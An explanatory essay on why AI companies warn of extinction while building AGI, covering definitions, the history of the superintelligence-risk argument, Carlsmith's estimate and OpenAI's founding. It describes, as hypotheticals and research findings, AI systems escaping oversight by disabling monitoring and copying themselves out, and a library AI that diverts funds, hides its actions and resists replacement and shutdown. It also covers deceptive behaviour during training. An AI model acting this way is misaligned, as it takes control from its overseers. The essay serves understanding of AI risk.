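# Why AI companies warn of extinction and build AGI anyway, and what this means for guardrails

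## The position and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Their leaders expect enormous benefits from AGI, but they also think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the companies have kept trying to build AGI since then.

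Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the view in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked the industry to slow down enough to keep the technology safe (Amodei, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, a line quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

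Some of their staff are blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his remark and similar ones, and describes companies going at full speed while all but begging for regulation. Other companies also warn about AI while building it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for urgent action in the "precious window" before AGI, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, has promised to pair new capabilities with guardrails, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence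 Risks*.

### What the words mean

Companies define AGI differently, and some count only economically valuable work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, sets a higher bar. It defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or beats human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could do an accountant's job and, after some training, a chemist's would be getting close.

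Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. Chess programs already far exceed grandmasters, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in fields such as physics, persuasion and military planning all at once. Amodei's favourite image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", falls on the border between AGI and superintelligence. Quartz describes it as millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed.

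An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be the deadliest in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The term covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If AI systems made every important decision and people could never take the power back, that would be an existential catastrophe even if no one died and everyone lived in reasonable comfort.

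Speakers often blur the two, even when they give numbers. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is for a "catastrophic outcome", while Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the danger described in an essay of Amodei's as "civilization-level damage", which people might in time repair. It would be a mistake to average these figures, or to treat the gap between two of them as a disagreement, without knowing what each speaker was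 estimating.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that merely insults its users does not qualify. They mostly discuss an active form, in which a system works to escape oversight, for instance by disabling its monitoring software and copying itself to outside servers. In the passive form, people might lose control without any system resisting them, if banks, ministries and armies came to rely on automated decisions that nobody could check.

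Even specialists disagree about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions differ even on whether control can ever be regained. They sorted the scenarios in the literature into three categories by how severe and how persistent they are. The mildest, "deviation", is harm that people can contain fairly easily. An AI agent that got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers train or test it, would count as a deviation if engineers soon shut it down. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The study left out the slow disempowerment of humans, one of the outcomes that the companies say they fear, because it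 is so uncertain.

Misuse is harm that people do by using AI as a tool, as when a terrorist gets a model's help in making a pathogen. The system usually does what its user wants, unlike in loss of control, where it does what nobody wants. The two can overlap, since a person could deliberately set a system to evade all control, but they require different remedies.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this can fail. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training, so the researchers could not have spotted the mistake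 from the agent's training scores. Aligning a model with its user would not by itself prevent misuse, because the model would also help a user who was a terrorist.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, when OpenAI was nervous about publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect.

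"Guardrails" is the loosest of these terms, and two people who both support them may mean different things, such as a content filter and a treaty. The word covers technical safeguards, company rules, laws and agreements meant to keep AI development and use safe. In 2025, for example, several developers released new models with extra technical safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the general method as stacking several protections, so that one may catch what another misses. Company rules include frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage risk as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, including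 loss of control. An agreement between rival companies, or between the United States and China, on how fast to proceed would also be a guardrail.

### The position as four claims

With these terms in hand, the view that Amodei, Altman and their colleagues share comes to this:

1. AGI would bring very large benefits.
2. AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
3. The size of that risk depends on how people build and govern AGI.
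4. So companies should build it, under guardrails.

On the first claim, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) predicts cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth. Altman expects people to do far more with AI than they did with steam engines or electricity. The second claim rests on an argument older than any of the companies: a system more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, might successfully resist correction.

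Amodei puts most weight on the third. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether a model helps somebody build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add and how they test them. Keeping control of a model depends, in his view, on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

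Even if all three claims are true, the fourth does not follow. Suppose a new kind of reactor would supply a continent with cheap power, and a bad design would poison the continent but a good one would not. Those facts alone don't justify building one. It would also matter whether anybody has the good design, and what would happen if the builder didn't build reactors. Claim 4 depends on two similar premises, which it leaves unstated.

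One premise is that guardrails can work, and can be ready in time. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This makes the whole position conditional on a technical judgement, though Anthropic is the one making it. Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet for superintelligence and that the company is not clearly on track to have one, which is a reason not to be too confident. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that methods of managing the risks were improving but insufficient. Timing matters more now that AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He estimates that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk,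 so he now wants to slow frontier development. The premise therefore depends partly on what rivals and governments will agree to, as well as on what engineers can do.

The other premise is that refusing to build would not be better, which depends greatly on who refuses. If one company drops out, others carry on, and Amodei argues that Anthropic's presence leaves the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. To use invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent without a careful company in the race and 15 percent with one, the careful company does good by joining. But a 15 percent chance of catastrophe remains, which no one would accept from an airline. Joining could also increase the risk, since a strong competitor makes everyone hurry; Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

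The point about rivals would not apply if everyone refused together. Amodei calls such a general stop infeasible, because too many actors can build powerful AI, and undesirable, because the world would lose the benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. The worry about authoritarian states, however, applies only to a stop that they ignore or cheat on. If they joined a stop that others could verify, the remaining objection would be the loss of the benefits. The case for building would then depend on whether those benefits are worth the risk that remains despite the guardrails.

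### Three ways to disagree

Some critics deny claim 2, or at least that the danger deserves the attention it gets. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Bengio and colleagues report two reasons for such doubts. One is that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, and the other is that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Someone who relies on monitoring is already trusting a guardrail, so their position is closer to Amodei's than to that of someone who thinks AI will never be capable enough.

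Others in this camp focus on how the warnings benefit those who issue them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats the inevitable arrival of godlike AI as a story that casts its builders as the only people able to protect everyone else. VandeHei and Allen report a cruder version, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour incumbents. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount a company's testimony, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

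A second camp holds claim 2 more firmly than the companies do, but rejects claims 3 and 4. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the dangers of advanced AI, say they believe that smarter-than-human AI will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade. MIRI can reject claim 3 and still think human choices matter, because its dispute is over whether anyone could build such a system carefully enough with present knowledge. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *Superintelligent AI*, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. As a law about AI, a prohibition is a guardrail in the broad sense, but the companies use the word for conditions under which work continues. The ban would also cover less than AI as a whole, or even AGI, so someone could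 support it and still welcome a system that does an accountant's job.

One can also accept building AGI but object to the guardrails, on the ground that they do more harm than good. This rejects only the last two words of claim 4. Guardrails can delay benefits such as medical cures, and Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. They can also put whoever is cautious first at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Bad rules can also outlast the fears that produced them. Bengio and colleagues call this half of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Altman's second thoughts about GPT-2 support the objection only slightly,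 since a mistaken worry about a weak model is little evidence about a strong one.

Karpf (2026) fits none of these camps. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely and that regulation can change how the technology develops, but he disputes whether the AI industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

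## Before 2015: the argument that superhuman machines could end humanity

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a 1951 BBC radio talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines, once they existed, to quickly surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Irony with a Point* observes that he was talking in particular about intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. In another warning that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing thought people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then we should "feel greatly humbled".

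Turing gave no reason why machines would use their abilities against people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered a partial one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to win war games. If the rules for victory left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. In both cases, the harm comes from carrying out a badly described task and requires no desire for power.

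I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's code-breaking team, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how to make it docile. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

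### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, originally tried to speed up its development. He founded the Singularity Institute to bring about the "singularity", the break in human history that he expected an intelligence explosion to cause. In 2001 he called "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the "Interim Meaning of Life", because it promised to solve many of the world's worst problems (quoted in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). He believed at the time that a superhuman intelligence would be too smart to go wrong.

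In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traces his change of mind to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, involving a device that forces a particular outcome without thinking. When he compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, he came to see all three as processes that narrow the range of possible futures. Such a process can get better at reaching a goal without the goal itself improving. In late 2002 he reexamined his 1997 design for an AI's goals and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

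Yudkowsky decided not to build AGI until he knew how to make it safe, and his institute, which later became MIRI, reversed its original mission. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, cites Good's paper and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought earlier ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The book became a best-seller, though The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "dense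 meditation".

### The argument step by step

The classic version begins with Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom expressed the speed of the explosion as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. In Bostrom's model, human designers put in constant effort and the system adds its own in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which may still be slow. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, every gain makes the next one easier. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. No real system could become infinitely intelligent, but the model shows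 how a project with a small lead might get far ahead before others could react. Bostrom thought one system might end up dominating the world.

That makes the system's goals very important, and the second step in the argument is that intelligence would not guarantee good ones. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it lose more reliably, but it would not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

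Thirdly, some things are useful for most goals, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A system can rarely achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one, and money, computing power and influence help with nearly everything. So it may have reasons to survive, gather resources and resist correction even though nobody gave it those aims. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people containing it.

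The fourth step is that people find it hard to specify goals that leave nothing important out, as Wiener's war machine and Yudkowsky's 1997 design both show. Machine learning makes this harder because developers select systems that behave well by some measure but, as Carlsmith points out, don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems acquire.

To see how the steps combine, imagine a library asks a very capable AI system to protect a medieval manuscript from decay for as long as possible. The system first adjusts the humidity. The building could still lose power, so it orders a generator, and it starts moving money out of the acquisitions budget to pay for this and other precautions. Then the librarians decide to replace it with a cheaper system. It calculates that the manuscript would be slightly less safe, so it has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by copying itself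 to an outside server. It also has a reason to hide this, because the librarians would stop it. When they find out and try to shut it down, they become a threat to the manuscript, as damp is. This can happen without the system disliking them, because its goal has no point at which the manuscript is safe enough.

The conflict depends on the goal having no end date, and on the system planning far ahead, considering any means, and being able to carry out its plans. If the librarians had asked it to hold the humidity at 50 percent until Friday, it would have had little to gain from resisting them. They could also tell it to accept being switched off, but they would need some way of checking that it had adopted this goal, because a system can follow an instruction in training without acquiring the goal behind it, as the coin-collecting agent did.

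### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, restated the argument as six premises about the world by 2070. His version does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant system. Each probability below assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. | 65% | 65% |
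| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
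| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 percent. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

The third and fifth premises lower the figure most. On the third, Carlsmith thought a *fully* safe system would be very difficult to build, but that developers might not need one. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and tests might expose many of the remaining problems. On the fifth, a trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control. Disasters on that scale could lead to recalls, new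 laws or international bans. But a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of getting caught.

He warned readers not to rely on the number. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks such systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65 percent with 100 and get 7.9 percent. Someone who trusts governments to respond well to early accidents will assign lower probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises.

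### Would intelligence explode?

Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude greater. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim that needs very good evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, world population growth was accelerating in 1960, when a famous model projected that the population would reach infinity in 2026.

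Growth could slow because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better algorithms still need chips, and chips need mines, factories and electricity. Physics also sets limits, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. And ability grows less than proportionally with computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear improvements.

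These points count heavily against Bostrom's equation. He supported his assumption that recalcitrance falls with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the doubling by spending vastly more on it. Capacity also can't be treated as intelligence, because computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the number of transistors on a chip grew by about that factor. With recalcitrance rising, the equation no longer produces an intelligence explosion.

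The economist Robin Hanson had pressed a similar point in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He asked what would convince an investor that a company could suddenly come to dominate most industries. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. That is a fair description of AGI, but it doesn't show how fast the company would grow.

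Thorstad's case is stronger against a takeover within days than against a few years of very fast progress. Moore's law lasted for decades while ideas were getting harder to find, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. AI systems that could do research would also add researchers, and they could be copied. They might still hit a limit, but Thorstad gives no reason to think it is near human ability. Judging whether AI is now speeding up its own development requires recent evidence, which Good and Bostrom did not have.

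Thorstad acknowledges that Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but he sees three new difficulties if there isn't one. Slower progress would give rivals time to compete for power and everyone else time to react. Less extraordinary systems might be unable to cause an existential catastrophe, since even using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably fall short of one. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. This last point had more force when human-level AI was expected around the middle of the century, as in the surveys Thorstad cites, than it does now that companies are asking how to slow down. The second is harder to answer. Carlsmith lists hacking, money, persuasion and weapons as routes to power, but no one has shown in detail how they would add up to permanent control over everyone. Carlsmith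 already allows for considerable doubt by giving his fifth premise a probability of 40 percent.

### Would it want power?

The orthogonality thesis might be true and still tell us little about the systems people will build. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with observing that it only covers what is possible in principle. In practice, intelligence and certain goals might tend to go together. Thorstad mentions the suggestion that a more intelligent system might reason better about morality, and so behave better if it already had some moral motivation. It would need that motivation because understanding morality is different from caring about it, and Carlsmith adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent humans are not encouraging. Even if the thesis is true, it only means that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The claim that bad goals are likely has to rest on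 the difficulty of specifying goals.

In 2008, a commenter called Roko raised a different objection to instrumental convergence under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Yudkowsky had pictured an AI as a utility maximiser, an agent that scores possible futures and always steers towards the highest score. Roko replied that some minds, including his own, don't work like this, and that there was no evidence that minds become utility maximisers when they modify themselves. An agent that only sometimes pursues goals might never seize resources. Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't maximisers but stood by his conclusion.

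Carlsmith replies with an argument that does not assume utility maximisation. It requires only that a system makes plans using a reasonably accurate model of the world, and that its objectives give it some use for power. That covers many more systems, but makes the conclusion less certain. The library's system seeks money and avoids shutdown because its goal is open-ended, and a system with short-term or limited goals might not. Deception is possible in fewer cases still. Carlsmith notes that to pretend to be safe during training, a system must care about what happens after deployment and must escape detection. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) turns his premises into claims that researchers can test. One claim relevant to deception is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

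Developers might also avoid the problem by not building agents. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 for neglecting "tool" AI, meaning software that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* quotes a comment in which the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted that it had not answered the objection in clear writing. Carlsmith's second premise partly answers the objection. He expects planning to be so useful for many tasks that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that plan, though he leaves a 20 percent chance that specialised tools would be enough.

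### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Some of the people most worried about AI think Carlsmith's method understates the risk. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". If a cautious person never gives any premise more than 90 percent, an argument with six premises gets at most 53 percent, and one with ten gets at most 35 percent, even if every premise is certain. People may also judge the later premises without properly imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the world would have ignored or mishandled many warnings, and further failures would seem more likely than they do today. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false.

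Carlsmith accepts the last point, and treats his figure as a lower bound for the danger from power-seeking AI. To check for the other biases, he redid the calculation with three premises: such systems become feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35 percent), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is again about 5 percent. The match is only mildly reassuring, because he had long been thinking in terms of six premises and wanted his numbers to be consistent. Using fewer premises can also make the estimate too high, by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith adds that his estimate might be too high because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

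### The founders who agreed

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, accepted much of the argument. In 2011 he answered questions about the risks of AI from Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu and was emailing researchers. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, barring a global catastrophe. Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said that if this meant within about a year of human-level AI, he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

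He was more doubtful about the intelligence explosion. He expected a human team to scale up the first human-level system before the system began improving itself, and said further progress could be very fast or impossible. He also worried that companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

Legg already disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to do. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the argument that a project which stops to work on safety will lose to one that doesn't. He had made this argument himself until he realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project could kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. Legg replied in the comments that solving safety first was a risky strategy. He thought it would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who tried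 it would be unlikely to build AGI first. He also thought they would probably miss important problems without a concrete design to study.

Sam Altman endorsed the warning in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. His reasoning closely followed the instrumental convergence argument. He wrote that a machine wouldn't have to be evil to kill everyone, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to people washing their hands, which they do without wishing bacteria any harm.

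In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He suggested that companies regularly show regulators what their systems can do. Beyond a certain point, he thought, the rules could confine development to computers cut off from the internet and require a person to approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. Superhuman machines could also solve many of humanity's problems, he added, but this was "not the default case". That June he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, as Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. Altman had thanked seven people for reading drafts of his two posts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and, "especially", Dario Amodei.

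## 2010 to 2022: companies founded to build what their founders feared

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, a year before Legg described its dangers to Kruel. Legg and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports, the founders insisted that Google set up an ethics board to oversee their technology and keep it out of military use. Google never said who sat on the board or what it decided, so outsiders could not tell whether it restrained anyone. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

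### OpenAI: "someone other than Google"

In 2015 DeepMind was the only major company explicitly trying to build AGI, according to the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), whose signatories include legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff. That May, three months after his blog posts about the danger of AI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

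Sam Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with startup-like pay for the researchers and a nonprofit to hold the technology on behalf of the world. In June 2015 he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that a panel of five, including himself, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, decide what counted as the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He also suggested waiting to release a letter about regulation until the lab was under way.

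These emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI. They show that he was undecided about the nonprofit form from the start. OpenAI has since stressed a November 2015 email in which he wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it was probably better. The Verge describes another email from that month in which he favoured an independent nonprofit that would make sure strong AI was "distributed widely to humanity".

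OpenAI launched in December as a nonprofit. Musk thought a $100 million pledge would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. He gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donations from all donors totaled $130.5 million, according to the open letter.

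That was far too little. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would require up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk asked for a majority stake and initial control, which he said would be temporary. Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that all of them had feared Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and said it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same. Musk broke off the talks. In January 2018 he declared OpenAI to be on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped its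 first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the original mission. It went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The emails are better evidence than the verdict of whether OpenAI betrayed its founding aims. They show that the founders wanted AGI to benefit everyone and did not want any one person to control it. They also show that within two years the same people, including Musk, were bargaining over shares in a company that would build it.

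### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He thought keeping it meant being unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

OpenAI turned this into a commitment in the Charter it published that April. The company said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

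If a careful rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI were well behind, then on a plain reading of the Charter, OpenAI should give up its own attempt and offer the rival its researchers and computers. But the Charter doesn't say who decides, so OpenAI would judge for itself whether the chance was 60 percent or 40, and whether the rival's values were good enough. The promise is weakest in a close race, where OpenAI thought the danger would be greatest, because a company that believes it is slightly ahead can say that nobody is about to build AGI before it does. In January 2025, as the open letter recalls, Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and he expected somebody to develop it during the president's term. If AGI is that close, several companies might each have a fair chance of building it within two years, and the Charter gives no rule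 for choosing between them.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. The nearest thing to it came in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Gizmodo reports that the merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Altman was back within days and the companies stayed separate. The talks arose from a crisis over who should run OpenAI, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

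OpenAI's restructuring put the promise in further doubt. Under the plan OpenAI was pursuing in April 2025, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company. The open letter listed the promise's fate as "unknown" and warned that the new company could easily abandon it even after endorsing it. The final arrangement, set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, is less drastic. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. It owns 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent, and staff, former staff and other investors own the rest. They all hold ordinary stock, which gains value as the company succeeds. In a draft of its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had said it would merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got "reduced or zero payouts". *Our structure* doesn't mention the Charter.

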